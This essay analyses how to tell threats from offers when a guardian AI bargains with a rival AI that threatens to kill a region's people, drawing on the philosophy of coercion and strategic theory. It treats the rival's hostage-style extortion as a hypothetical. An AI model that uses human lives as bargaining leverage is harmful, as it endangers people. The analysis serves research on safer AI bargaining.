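# Distinguishing threats from offers when an AI bargains over human lives

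## How the same proposal can be a threat or an offer

Threats and offers are both conditional proposals, in which one party tells another "if you do A, I will do X; if not, I will do Y" and hopes the other will do A. A gunman who demands a wallet makes a threat, and a shopkeeper who names a price makes an offer. Lawyers and philosophers care about the difference because a threat can invalidate consent, as when a patient agrees to surgery under threat. Strategists care because giving in to one threatener gives the next one a reason to try. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces most of the modern philosophical debate to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. The strategic literature is a little older, and its stock examples are strikes, kidnappings and nuclear deterrence.

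The difference also matters for AI systems, which will deal more with one another as they do more tasks by themselves. Some of those dealings may include threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial example. Alice wants Bob out of a local market and says that unless he leaves, she will spend $100 on advertisements against his business. She has no other use for the advertisements. If Bob's AI agent refuses and she goes ahead, she has wasted $100 and Bob is worse off too.

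Suppose that one AI, the guardian, values human lives, and that another AI, the rival, controls a region where people live. The rival tells the guardian that it will spare the people if the guardian hands over some of its resources, and that they will die if the guardian refuses. The guardian has to work out whether this is extortion or a trade. It may have good reason to refuse extortion on principle, but refusing a trade would let the people die and gain nothing. The guardian can't tell which it is from the wording, because the rival could send the same message in either case.

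### Two conditionals and a baseline

Philosophers use "proposal" more broadly than most people do. Ordinarily, the recipient of a proposal is free to turn it down, so a demand at gunpoint hardly fits. Scott Anderson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* that the broader use highlights how a gunman and a merchant both work by changing what the other person gets for each choice.

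Any such proposal splits into two conditionals, one for the case where the recipient does A and one for the case where it does not. The recipient's choice determines which one takes effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* gives a simple procedure for classifying the pair. The first step is to find which of the two consequences the recipient likes less. The second is to compare the conditional that contains it with a baseline, the situation used to judge whether refusing leaves the recipient worse off.

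An armed robber tells a passer-by that he will harm her if she keeps her valuables and will not if she hands them over. She likes the first outcome less, so we compare that one with the baseline, which is what would normally happen. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the robber has made refusing worse than the baseline, and his proposal is a threat.

A travel salesman's proposal has the same structure. If the customer pays, he will provide a holiday, and if she doesn't, he won't. She prefers the first outcome, so the second conditional determines whether the proposal is a threat. Going without a free holiday is normal, so refusing leaves her where she was and the proposal is an offer.

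The comparison covers only what the proposer will do, not the price. The customer may well think the holiday is too expensive and prefer to keep her money, but that makes the proposal a poor offer rather than a threat.

The wording of a proposal can't always show whether it is a threat or an offer. A robber in an alley can say "your money or your life", and so, in effect, can a drug company with the only cure for a fatal disease. Either way, the listener pays or dies, and would rather pay. The two proposals differ in their baseline, because the robber's victim would have walked home alive, while the company's patient would have died of the disease. Somebody who thinks the company owes sick people the drug may insist that it is making a threat, but that is a disagreement about the baseline, which the wording can't resolve.

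From here on, a threat is a proposal that leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline if it refuses, and an offer is one that leaves it no worse off. Extortion is using a threat to demand payment. A demand can be extortion in this sense and still be fair. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the American civil rights movement's boycotts, many of which would count as extortion on some views of what the baseline was.

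### The guardian and the rival in numbers

In this example, one million people live in the region, and the guardian would give up at most 100 units of resources to keep them alive. The rival asks for 20 units.

The story has two versions. In the land version, the rival wants the region for its own use, perhaps for power plants and computing centres. Clearing the land is worth 8 units to the rival and kills everyone who lives there as a side effect. In the hostage version, the rival has no use for the land. Killing the people would use up energy and equipment worth 3 units to the rival and bring it no benefit. Their deaths matter to it only as leverage over the guardian.

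The table gives what each side gains or loses, counting from a situation in which the people live and nobody pays.

| What happens | Guardian | Rival, land version | Rival, hostage version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian pays, people live | −20 | +20 | +20 |
| Guardian refuses, people die | −100 | +8 | −3 |
| Guardian refuses, people live | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guardian pays, people die anyway | −120 | +28 | +17 |

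The guardian has a single column because its results are the same in both versions. If it believes the rival, it expects to lose 20 by accepting the proposal or 100 by refusing. A guardian that compared only these losses would accept every time and consider itself 80 units better off.

The versions differ in the rival's payoffs. Once the guardian has refused, a rival in the land version gains 8 units by going ahead and nothing by stopping, while a rival in the hostage version loses 3 by going ahead and nothing by stopping. The guardian cannot see these payoffs in the message, and it should not expect the rival to be honest about them, since a rival holding hostages has an obvious motive to pretend that it only wants the land.

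A rule that sorts messages by how the sender uses them will not separate the two versions. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) codes a message as a threat if the sender signals that it will worsen the other side's position unless the other side gives way. "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further" qualifies. Saying that the talks may fail does not, and mentioning a fallback qualifies only if the sender uses it as leverage. This is a reasonable way to tell pressure from information in a transcript. But the rival uses the deaths as leverage in both versions, so both would probably be coded as threats, even the one in which the people would have died if the rival had never sent a message.

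### Threats, warnings and promises

The economist Thomas Schelling's definition of a threat does separate the two versions. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he defines a threat as an announcement that one will do something if the other party fails to comply, when one would plainly prefer not to do it once the moment came. His examples include threatening to bump a car that does not yield the right of way and threatening a costly strike over a few cents of wages. Schelling prefers the word "warning" when the speaker would have every reason to carry out the act. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would gladly call them, but he is making a threat if he says that he will shoot.

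By this test, the rival in the hostage version is making a threat, because it would lose 3 units by killing the people, and the rival in the land version is giving a warning, because it would gain 8 by clearing the land. The test compares the rival's own two options after a refusal, not the rival's loss with the guardian's. Schelling argues that a threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener. The driver of a new car can threaten to smash into an old one, and the threat may succeed if the other driver believes it. If the rival would lose 150 units instead of 3 by killing the people, its message would still be a threat, though a much harder one to believe.

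Philosophers tend to draw the line slightly differently. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson imagines that N plans to beat M up if M does a certain thing, and that L, who has no part in the plan, tells M about it. L's message may influence M's choice as much as a threat would. But L has only reported an existing danger, and may have done M a favour, whereas a threatener creates a danger, or at least a constraint, that would not otherwise exist.

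In the hostage version, the danger arises from the attempt to get paid. In the land version, the danger existed before the message, as it did for M. Unlike L, though, the rival is reporting its own plans, so it plays the roles of both L and N. Schelling's notion of a warning covers such a speaker, but Anderson's example does not. Whether it should count against the rival that it is the source of the danger is a separate question, which matters a good deal later. For now, a warning is a statement of what will happen anyway, whether or not the speaker will be the one to do it. A warning alone asks for nothing. If the speaker also asks for something in return for preventing the harm, the result is a proposal and has to be classified like any other.

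Every demand for payment also needs a promise. Schelling points out that threatening spies with relentless pursuit won't flush them out without a promise of immunity, because a spy who expects the same treatment either way has no reason to come forward. He treats "threat" and "promise" as names for two aspects of one tactic, in which one party commits to responding in a certain way to what the other does.

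The table shows that the guardian has more reason to doubt the threat in the hostage version and the promise in the land version. If the guardian refuses in the hostage version, the rival must spend 3 units on killings that can no longer earn it anything. Its promise is more credible, because once it has received its 20 units, it does better by letting the people live (20) than by killing them (17). In the land version, the threat to clear the land after a refusal is credible, but the rival would also gain by clearing it after a payment, which would bring its total to 28 instead of 20. The guardian therefore needs some assurance that the rival will keep its promise, such as payment in instalments or control over part of the land.

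### Proposals that mix a threat with an offer

Some proposals combine a reward for complying with a penalty for refusing. The philosopher Hillel Steiner called them throffers. "Kill this man and I will pay you; refuse and I will kill you" is a throffer.

Steiner tried to define offers, threats, and throffers by comparing how good complying is for the recipient (*a*), how good refusing is (*b*), and how good things would have been with no proposal (*n*). In an offer, *a* > *b* = *n*. In a threat, *n* > *a* > *b*. In a throffer, *a* > *n* > *b*.

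Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, showed that these inequalities misclassify easy cases. Suppose somebody offers a handful of beans for a cow. The owner would rather keep the cow, so *b* > *a*, and by Steiner's test this is not an offer, though it plainly is one. Now suppose somebody demands the cow in return for the beans and will kill the owner if she declines. She would rather lose the cow than die, but would rather not have been approached, so *n* > *a* > *b*. By Steiner's test this is a pure threat, although she would still receive the beans for the cow.

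Stevens fixes this by comparing each option, doing A and not doing A, with how good that same option would have been without the proposal. An offer improves one option and leaves the other unchanged, a threat worsens one and leaves the other unchanged, and a throffer improves one and worsens the other.

The table below applies the test to the guardian, where A is handing over 20 units. In the land version, if the guardian handed over the units with no proposal in play, it would lose both the units and the people, so the value is −120. The third row is the hostage version with one addition. If the guardian pays, the rival will also hand over an engineering design that is worth 30 units to the guardian and that the guardian could not get elsewhere.

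| Version | Pay (*a*) | Refuse (*b*) | Pay, no proposal (*c*) | Refuse, no proposal (*d*) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | −20 | −100 | −120 | −100 | Offer |
| Hostage | −20 | −100 | −20 | 0 | Threat |
| Hostage, with the design | +10 | −100 | −20 | 0 | Throffer |

Steiner's simpler test agrees with Stevens's on all three rows, but the two disagree when the price is too high. If the rival in the land version asked for 120 units, the guardian would do better to refuse and lose 100, so the proposal would fail Steiner's condition for an offer. On Stevens's test it is still an offer, because it makes paying less bad than it would have been and doesn't change the consequences of refusing. Stevens's test is surely right here, because hearing an outrageous price gives the guardian a reason to haggle but doesn't worsen the people's prospects.

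The baseline for every verdict in the table is what would have happened without the proposal. The verdicts may differ if the baseline is instead what the rival owes the people, or what it would do if it were sure that nobody would ever pay.

The third row matters in practice because a rival can add a reward to almost any demand. With the design included, the guardian would come out 10 units ahead by paying, and it might even be glad that the rival had got in touch. But if it refuses, it still loses 100 units that it would not normally have lost. The analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts throffers as threats, because the outcome the recipient likes less leaves it worse off than normal, even if the other outcome includes a reward. The guardian can always offer to buy the design for 20 units, with the people left out of the bargain. If the rival accepts, they have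 made an ordinary trade.

### Refusing threats without refusing trade

A refusal policy is a standing rule, known to others, of not paying in response to threats. It can deter threats because a threat is worth making only if it might work. Schelling observes that a person who is visibly too obstinate to heed a threat may deter anyone from making it, and that a kidnapper can expect no ransom if he cannot reach the victim's family. He even floats, as a perhaps impractical idea, a law that would confine the friends and relatives of anyone kidnapped, so that nobody could pay. The obstinacy has to be visible beforehand, because being unreachable does not help once the sender has bound himself to the threat. If the policy fails to deter, both sides lose. In the hostage version, a million people die and the rival is 3 units poorer. When the policy is worth that risk is a hard question, but the argument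 for it depends on there being a threat to discourage. It does not support refusing every proposal with an "or else" in it, because ordinary trade is full of them. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes trade negotiations as "a series of repeated threats from both sides", each side implying that it will walk away if it does not get its terms. A buyer who refused to deal under that kind of pressure could not make even ordinary purchases. A guardian that applied its refusal policy to the land version would lose lives that it values at 100 units in order to keep 20, and it would discourage nothing, since the rival gains 8 by clearing the region whether or not it ever expects to be paid.

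## Comparing the proposal with what is expected and with what is owed

A guardian that refuses threats but accepts reasonable offers needs a baseline to compare the rival's proposal with. Philosophers have mostly argued over two. The expected baseline is what would normally or predictably happen without the proposal. The moral baseline is what the proposer ought to do, or what the affected people have a right to. The two baselines agree in the hostage version, because the rival would otherwise leave the people alone, as it ought to. They differ in the land version, because the rival would otherwise clear the region, which it ought not to do.

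### Nozick's conditions for coercion

In his 1969 essay, "Coercion", Nozick asked when it is true that one party, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing something, A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy simplifies his answer to six conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less desirable to Q than not doing A.
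4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly to make that consequence less likely.

For the guardian, A is keeping the 20 units. The fifth condition requires coercion to succeed, so if the guardian refuses, the rival has only tried to coerce it. Kiener reports that many theorists drop this requirement when they are studying the coercer's technique rather than the victim's responsibility. The guardian has to classify the proposal before it answers, so it can set the condition aside and ask only whether the rival is making a threat.

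Nozick's full list also has a condition about motive. According to *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university course handout, part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence must be that it makes A worse for Q. Like Schelling's definition, this separates threats from warnings, but the handout marks one case as disputed. In that case, workers are about to vote on forming a union, and their employer announces that it will close the business if they form one. The employer really would rather close than deal with a union, but it makes the announcement to sway the vote.

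The rival in the land version resembles that employer. It would clear the region for the 8 units even if no one received its message, but it sends the message to get paid. It may therefore be making a threat if the motive for the message is what counts, but not if the motive for the act is. The hostage version is clearly a threat, because the rival's only reason to kill is the effect on the guardian.

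### Where the two baselines diverge

Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the announced consequence with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each of those words can describe what will happen or what should happen. A teacher who expects her pupils to behave may be predicting that they will or insisting that they must. Nozick recognized this ambiguity and built cases around it.

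In one of Nozick's cases, an owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave has done. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. By the expected baseline this is an offer, because the slave would be beaten anyway, so refusing leaves him no worse off. By the moral baseline it is a threat, because nobody should beat him or own him. Nozick sides with the moral baseline.

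In another case, Nozick uses the expected baseline. A drug dealer regularly sells an addict a dose for $20, and one day refuses to sell unless the addict also assaults someone of the dealer's choosing. If dealers ought not to sell drugs at all, then by the moral baseline the addict is owed no dose, and the dealer takes nothing from him by withholding it. But compared with the usual sale, going without leaves the addict worse off, so Nozick thinks the dealer is making a threat.

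He explains the switch with the rule that, when the baselines differ, we should use the course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten than get his usual beating, and the addict would rather get his usual dose than none.

Since the recipient will always prefer the better baseline, the rule treats a proposal as a threat whenever refusing leaves the recipient below either baseline. In the land version, the guardian's result after a refusal is −100. The expected baseline is also −100, but the moral baseline is 0, because the people should live and nobody should have to pay for it. The rule selects 0, so the land version counts as a threat. A guardian that refused every threat under this rule would refuse more proposals than if it used either baseline alone, and it would lose the people in the land version. Nozick's condition about motives counts against calling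 the land version a threat, since the rival is not clearing the land to put pressure on the guardian. His account therefore doesn't settle the land version, where the guardian most needs an answer.

The drug-dealer case is also weaker than it looks. According to the Nozick handout, a shop that has sold bread for 10 lira all year and then raises the price sharply is changing the terms of an offer, not threatening anyone. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, credits a similar objection to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and replies that the distinction depends on what the buyer could do without the seller, such as getting a better price elsewhere. Past conduct is a poor guide for the guardian too. A rival that has left the region alone for years may have had no use for the land until now, so its record alone won't show which version the guardian faces.

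Michael Gorr extended Nozick's rule to let the recipient's preferences decide every case, arguing that if they matter when the baselines differ, it is unclear why they should matter less when the baselines coincide. The Stanford entry objects that people can want almost anything. Workers would like their wages without working, and customers would like free electricity. If those preferences set the baseline, an employer who will fire people for shirking and a utility that will cut off customers for not paying are both making coercive threats, and ordinary commerce is full of coercion.

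Gorr tried to avoid this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, he counted only preferences about what the proposer might do, not about what the proposer might fail to do, so a shopkeeper's failure to give away goods is not a threat. But he accepted that if Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith proposes to stop for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones. This is a serious problem for a guardian with a refusal policy, because it could never pay anybody to give up an activity it disliked, such as paying a landowner to leave a forest standing. The land version would be a threat on Gorr's account, but so would nearly every deal of that kind.

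### What counts as expected

Nozick's swimmer case shows how ambiguous the word "expected" is. In the version in Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986), B's boat has capsized near the middle of a large lake that few people visit, and B has been swimming for hours and is nearly exhausted. A arrives in another boat and says that B may climb in if and only if B promises to pay $10,000 within three days.

If A had never come along, B would almost certainly have drowned. Compared with that, refusing leaves B no worse off, so the proposal is an offer. Feinberg finds this counterintuitive and looks for a baseline that avoids it. The moral baseline does so if A has a duty to rescue B unconditionally. Another possible baseline keeps the scene as it is, including A's presence, and removes only what A says he will do if B refuses, which is to leave B in the water. Feinberg calls this the *talis qualis* test,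 from the legal Latin for "exactly as it is".

He applies these tests to the swimmer, the slave and a case from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, in which a banker tells a woman who is behind on her mortgage that he will foreclose unless she sleeps with him. The last two rows of the table show the same tests for the rival.

| Case | Expected baseline | Same scene without the announced act | Moral baseline |
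|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Slave | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Banker | Offer | Threat | Offer |
| Land version | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Hostage version | Threat | Threat | Threat |

The banker's proposal is an offer by the moral baseline because the bank is entitled to foreclose on an unpaid mortgage. Feinberg takes it to be common sense that the swimmer receives a threat while the slave and the woman receive offers, but no column gives all three results. The middle column doesn't help the guardian because it gives "threat" for both versions. It would also classify a baker's ordinary sale as a threat, because without the baker's refusal to hand over unpaid bread, the customer would have free bread.

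Feinberg's solution is to refine the expected baseline. He asks what generally happens when a drowning swimmer, B, meets a boat whose crew could easily help. Where Feinberg lives, the crew rescues the swimmer, so B has good reason to expect a free rescue and A's proposal is a threat. Feinberg accepts the awkward consequence that if boat crews on large lakes were generally pirates, B could only be grateful for a chance to buy his life, and A would be making an offer. In his view, the moral baseline gives the wrong answer wherever the prevailing practice is immoral.

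Feinberg applies the same reasoning to a case very close to the land version. After a war, a conqueror tells a captured soldier he will spare him if the soldier swears lifelong allegiance. On the assumptions of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, conquerors normally kill such captives and are permitted to, so the captive already faces death and the proposal is an offer. Feinberg compares threatening him with death to "inviting an already seated person to sit down".

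The guardian still has to decide what to leave out when it asks what would otherwise happen. Feinberg lists six possibilities for the swimmer, from what would happen if A's boat had never appeared to what happens to people in the middle of lakes generally. In the land version, if we take away only the rival's message, the people die. If we take away the rival, they live, since nobody else wants the region. In the swimmer's case, by contrast, taking away A and his boat leaves B to drown. Taking away only the message is the better choice for the guardian, because refusing to pay won't make the rival vanish. Whether it should matter that the rival is the source of the danger is a separate question.

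### Rights as the baseline

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, *Coercion*, is the most prominent defence of a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it means the proposer will make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but refusing would still be a reasonable choice if the demand were to commit murder.

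Two cases in Garnett's *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018) show the appeal of the first part. B urgently needs some medicine. In one case, a private pharmacist sells it to B for $50, a fair and affordable price. In the other, a publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to hand it out free, demands a $50 kickback. In both cases B pays $50 and gets the medicine, and would have gone without it by refusing. Yet only the public pharmacist seems to have coerced B, who could fairly ask for the money back. The relevant difference is that B already had a right to the public pharmacist's medicine.

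Under the first part of the test, both versions of the rival's proposal are threats, provided that the people's right not to be killed counts in the guardian's favour. The second part is harder to apply because it suits a court judging afterwards whether the victim should bear responsibility for giving in, and the guardian has yet to decide. Refusing would be far worse for it than paying, which seems to leave it no reasonable choice, but refusal may be quite reasonable if paying would bring more demands. To know whether the rival's threat is coercive in Wertheimer's sense, the guardian would first have to know whether it should pay, which is the question it wanted the classification to help answer.

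A moral baseline can also miss threats. Lyons imagines a donor who has given money to a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor doesn't owe the college anything, and justice may require the college to admit more women, so stopping would leave the college no worse off than it ought to be. Zimmerman still counts this as a coercive threat. Suppose that a rival has been sending free medicine to the region because this helps its own research. It tells the guardian that it will stop unless it gets 20 units, although stopping would leave it worse off than continuing. If the rival has no duty to send medicine, the moral baseline makes this an offer, and the guardian might give up 20 units for medicine that would have kept coming for free.

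Lyons, whom Zimmerman quotes, tried to cover both kinds of case with one definition. An offer is coercive if the proposer knows that the recipient is rationally reluctant to trade on these terms, and the recipient knows either that it has a right to the thing on easier terms or that the proposer would have given it on easier terms if the chance to trade had not arisen. The hostage version fits the second alternative, since the rival would have let the people live for nothing. The land version can qualify only through the first. But both alternatives depend on what the recipient knows, and the guardian doesn't know which version it is in.

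### Offers that coerce

Some philosophers think that offers can coerce as well as threats, which matters if the guardian's policy is to resist coercion in general. Feinberg's main example is a millionaire who offers to pay for the only surgery that can save a woman's child, on condition that she becomes his mistress for a time. Refusing would leave her no worse off than if he had proposed nothing, so this is an offer. But she faces the same choice as if a gunman threatened to kill the child unless she agreed.

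Feinberg concludes that the offer is coercive even though it adds to her freedom. He pictures her options as railway track. Before the offer, the only open line leads to the child's death. The millionaire adds a line without closing any, whereas the gunman closes a line that was open. Feinberg thinks this difference matters legally. Unlike the gunman, the millionaire could cite her consent as a defence against a charge of rape.

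Feinberg also measures the pressure a proposal exerts. His measures are easy to compute for the guardian, which loses 20 by paying and 100 by refusing.

- Differential coercive pressure, the gap between the two costs, is 80.
- Coercive force, the cost of the outcome the recipient is trying to avoid, is 100.
- Total coercive burden, the sum of both costs, is 120.
- The coercive minimum, the cost of the better option, is 20.

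The measures can move in different directions. If the rival cut its demand to 5 units, the gap would grow to 95, while the total burden would fall to 105 and the minimum to 5. Alan Fuchs made the point with a series of millionaires who demand less and less in return for the surgery, ending with one who asks the woman only to pour him a brandy. Measured by the gap between her options, this last proposal is the most coercive, though she would hardly mind accepting it. But all these numbers are the same in the land and hostage versions, so the guardian can't tell from the pressure on it whether the rival is making a threat.

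Zimmerman looks at the proposer's conduct instead of the pressure. He wants an account without moral terms, so he uses the expected baseline throughout and accepts that the slave owner is making an offer. The offer is coercive because the slave would strongly prefer a starting point in which he is not a slave. Since almost everybody would prefer some different starting point, Zimmerman also requires that the preferred situation be feasible and that the proposer be actively preventing the recipient from having it.

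He illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and the next day offers him a miserable job as the alternative to starving. The other, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, reaches him first and offers him an equally miserable job. Both exploit him, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only he is keeping the man from the better jobs on the mainland. By the same reasoning, the millionaire exploits the woman without coercing her unless he helped cause her troubles, for instance by infecting the child.

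In the land version, the rival's offer is coercive on Zimmerman's account. The guardian would much prefer to have the people alive and keep its 20 units, and the rival is preventing this by being about to kill them. If the rival left them alone, it would forgo the 8 units it would gain from the land, but Zimmerman disregards the proposer's losses when the proposer is actively preventing the better situation. A slave owner, for example, can't claim that freeing his slaves is unfeasible because he would lose money. Feinberg reaches a similar result by different reasoning, classing the Hobbesian conqueror's proposal as a coercive offer.

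The hostage version is a coercive threat on both accounts. Both versions are therefore coercive, but only the hostage version is a threat, while the land version is an offer. A vow never to yield to coercion is much broader than a vow never to yield to threats, and a guardian that made it would have to let the people in the land version die. The word "coercive" may still be useful for judging how badly the rival is behaving.

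### The charge of circularity

Zimmerman's complaint against moral baselines arose from an old dispute over whether employers coerce poor workers into accepting low wages. Both sides thought they were arguing about freedom, and that coercive wages would count against capitalism. If coercion depends on rights, we must first settle whether employers are within their rights. After that, Zimmerman says, nobody needs to know whether the wages are coercive, because "the only real issue would already have been decided". He adds that a moral baseline gives the wrong explanation of why coercion is wrong. On that explanation, coercion is wrong because the coercer had already broken a duty. This leaves out what coercion does to the victim, which is to frustrate a desire not to face such a choice, or to use the victim's preferences as a mere tool.

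A guardian could reason in the same circle. It might refuse the rival because the proposal is extortion, and call the proposal extortion because the rival has no right to kill the people. Calling it extortion then adds nothing to the claim that the killing would be wrong. That claim is true in both versions, but it doesn't show that refusing is the right response in either.

Defenders of moral baselines reply, among other things, that the account is not circular if the rights can be established without a judgment about coercion. In Garnett's pharmacy, the rules of the public health service entitle B to the medicine, and we can establish that without deciding whether anybody has coerced anybody. The people's right not to be killed is at least as independent of such judgments. The charge of circularity is therefore much weaker here than in the dispute over wages, where the rights themselves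 are in question. It would be stronger if the rival disputed a right, for example by claiming that it owned the region's water and proposing to sell the people a share.

Berman (2002) replies more generally, in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims*, that people ask whether somebody acted under coercion because something moral or legal depends on the answer, and that nonmoral facts alone cannot supply it. Garnett accepts that a concept which depends on rights can't be among the most basic concepts in a moral theory, and in response distinguishes two concepts of coercion. One covers wrongs and excuses, and depends on rights. The other covers something bad in a person's life, subjection to somebody else's will, which can happen even when nobody violates any rights.

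These replies rescue the moral baseline as a way of judging the rival, but they help less when it is used as a guide to refusing. By that baseline the land version is a threat, even though refusing would not deter the rival in that case.

Taking morality out of the baseline altogether has its own difficulties, which appear most clearly in a 1923 essay by Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia. Hale argued that property is coercive because an owner can, with the state's help, exclude everyone else from a factory and use that power to set terms for letting them in. In his view, workers coerce the owner in turn by withholding their labour. Hale used "coercion" as a plain description, without blame, and held that transferring property only moves the coercion around.

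In *Are markets coercive?* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026), Zwolinski calls the flaw in this view "baseline nihilism". Hale in effect compares people's options with what they would be under some other set of rules. Every set of rules leaves somebody with fewer options than some alternative would, so every set counts as coercive, and the word can't help us choose between them. Zwolinski applies the same reasoning to rights over one's own body, which also exclude other people and which the state also enforces. Zwolinski argues that if Hale is right about factories, somebody who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the dying patient who needs it.

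On Hale's view, the rival coerces the guardian in both versions, and the guardian also coerces the rival by withholding 20 units that the rival wants. That description may be accurate, but it wouldn't help a refusal policy decide which proposals to refuse. Hale wanted only to show that the state was already taking sides when it enforced property rights, so this is not a flaw in his argument. Zwolinski's objection is to later writers who use that argument to condemn markets.

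Zwolinski himself proposes identifying coercion without using moral terms and then asking how much it matters. That depends on how important the options it closes off are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one party controls the other. These questions would help the guardian judge how serious its situation is. If it could easily evacuate the people, for example, the rival would have much less power over it. But the deaths and the available alternatives are the same in the land and hostage versions, so the guardian can't tell which one it is facing by grading the coercion.

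### A rival without duties, and people outside the bargain

The moral baseline assumes that the rival ought to behave in a certain way. An AI might recognise no duties at all, which raises the question of whether the baseline applies to it. The baseline does not require the rival's agreement. A robber who thinks that property is a fiction still makes a threat when he demands a wallet, because the victim or the court, not the robber, decides whether the demand is a threat.

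A harder possibility is that the rival has no duties to ignore. Hobbes held that nothing is unjust where no common power can enforce agreements. If no authority stands over both AIs, then on his view the rival has no duty to spare the people, and their deaths do not fall below the moral baseline. The land version would then be an offer by both baselines, like the conqueror's proposal to the captive. Immanuel Kant disagreed. He held that a condition without a state need not be unjust, but that rights in it are provisional because no judge has the authority to settle disputes over them. The guardian could then hold that the rival is violating the people's rights, but it would have nobody to appeal to.

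It is also possible that the rival, like a storm, cannot have duties. A right that nobody has a duty to respect is hard to make sense of, so the guardian would have to look for the duty elsewhere, perhaps with whoever built the rival. Even then, the rival would differ from a storm. The Stanford entry points out that the weather is unaffected by the incentives of the people it endangers, whereas a coercer may give up if victims refuse to yield. Even a rival with no morals can work out that it would lose 3 units and gain nothing by killing hostages, so the guardian's refusal could deter it in the hostage version.

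Another difficulty is that the people whose lives are at stake are not a party to the bargain. Wertheimer's test depends on whether the proposer would violate the rights of the recipient, who here is the guardian. Killing a million people violates their rights rather than the guardian's, unless the guardian has some claim of its own, such as a treaty that protects the region. Taken strictly, the test could therefore imply that even the hostage version is not a threat. That would be absurd, because it would also imply that most ransom notes sent to a family are not threats.

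Garnett words the condition more broadly, requiring a coercer to propose violating *someone's* rights, not necessarily the recipient's. Feinberg connects the recipient and the victim in another way, through what he calls vicarious harm. If B has an interest in C's welfare, then A can harm B by harming C. His gunman coerces the mother by threatening to shoot her child. The guardian's loss of 100 units is a vicarious harm because it arises from the value the guardian places on the people's lives.

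So the guardian can use the people's rights to fix the moral baseline and its own losses to measure how much refusing would hurt it. The two can differ. If the rival proposed to demolish an empty monument that the guardian values at 100 units and in which nobody has any rights, the guardian would feel the same pressure to pay, but by the moral baseline there would be no threat. If the rival proposed to kill people the guardian cared very little about, their rights would be just as strong, but the guardian would have little reason of its own to pay, and a proposal aimed at it would probably fail.

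The expected baseline is less of a problem because, without the proposal, the same events would happen to the people and to the guardian. They may value those events differently. The guardian's limit is 100 units, and the people might well think their lives are worth more. This affects how much the guardian should be willing to pay, but not whether refusing leaves the people worse off than they would otherwise have been. By the expected baseline, refusing leaves both the people and the guardian worse off in the hostage version, and neither worse off in the land version.

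### Choosing the test by its purpose

According to Kiener, Berman denies that a "single unified conception of coercion" serves every context. Berman separates at least three questions: whether a threat is wrongful interference, whether it reduces the victim's blame for what the victim then does, and whether it invalidates consent. Kiener's example is a threat to break a person's window unless that person kills someone. The threat may be wrongful, but it is far too weak to excuse the killing. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on Wertheimer, attributes a similar view to him. On his view, facts that invalidate a confession need not relieve somebody of responsibility for a crime. He too allowed several baselines, and held that the choice depends on what is at issue.

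The moral baseline is the right one for judging whether the rival deserves blame, or whether a court or treaty body should punish it, and by that baseline the rival is at fault in both versions. The moral baseline also bears on whether a promise made under this pressure binds the guardian. If the guardian promises 20 units to save the people and can later avoid handing them over, it may be entitled to do so in either version, but it would then find it harder to make a deal the next time lives depended on one.

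Whether to apply the refusal policy depends on deterrence, so the guardian needs the expected baseline, which is based on what the rival is likely to do rather than what it owes. Under this baseline, the hostage version is a threat and the land version is an offer, which is the useful answer in both cases.

Using the expected outcome as the baseline has one serious weakness, which the slave case already exposed. Suppose the rival has no use for any land, but every month it picks a region, demands payment, and kills the people there if the guardian refuses. After a year of this, anybody would predict that the people in the next region will die unless the guardian pays. If that prediction set the baseline, the rival's past killings would turn its next threat into an offer. The guardian would be counting killings that the rival carried out only to make its threats believable, and ignoring what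 the rival would do if it were certain that nobody would ever pay.

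## Asking what the proposer would do if nobody would pay

The no-payment baseline is what the proposer would do if it were certain that nobody would ever pay. It gives the right answer for the rival that kills people every month, because the rival loses 3 units with each killing and gains nothing directly. If it had been certain from the start that no payment would come, it would have left every region alone. Its demand is therefore a threat, no matter how many earlier threats it has carried out.

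Discussions of decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, apply the same idea to the target's reputation. A comment on *Implicit extortion*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about AI agents that learn by trial and error, distinguishes extortion from trade by whether the target benefits from being known to pay. You are worse off if other people expect you to pay extorters, and better off if they expect you to pay trading partners.

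### What each reputation costs the guardian

Suppose everybody knows that the guardian never pays. In the hostage version, the rival can predict the refusal before it makes a demand. It would then lose 3 units by killing the people and gain or lose nothing by letting them live, so it has no reason to make the demand, or to follow through if it makes one anyway. The guardian loses nothing. In the land version, the rival predicts the same refusal, but clearing the region still brings it 8 units, so it goes ahead and the guardian loses 100.

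Now suppose everybody knows that the guardian pays. Both rivals ask for 20 units and get them. The guardian loses 20 either way, provided it has secured the rival's promise in the land version.

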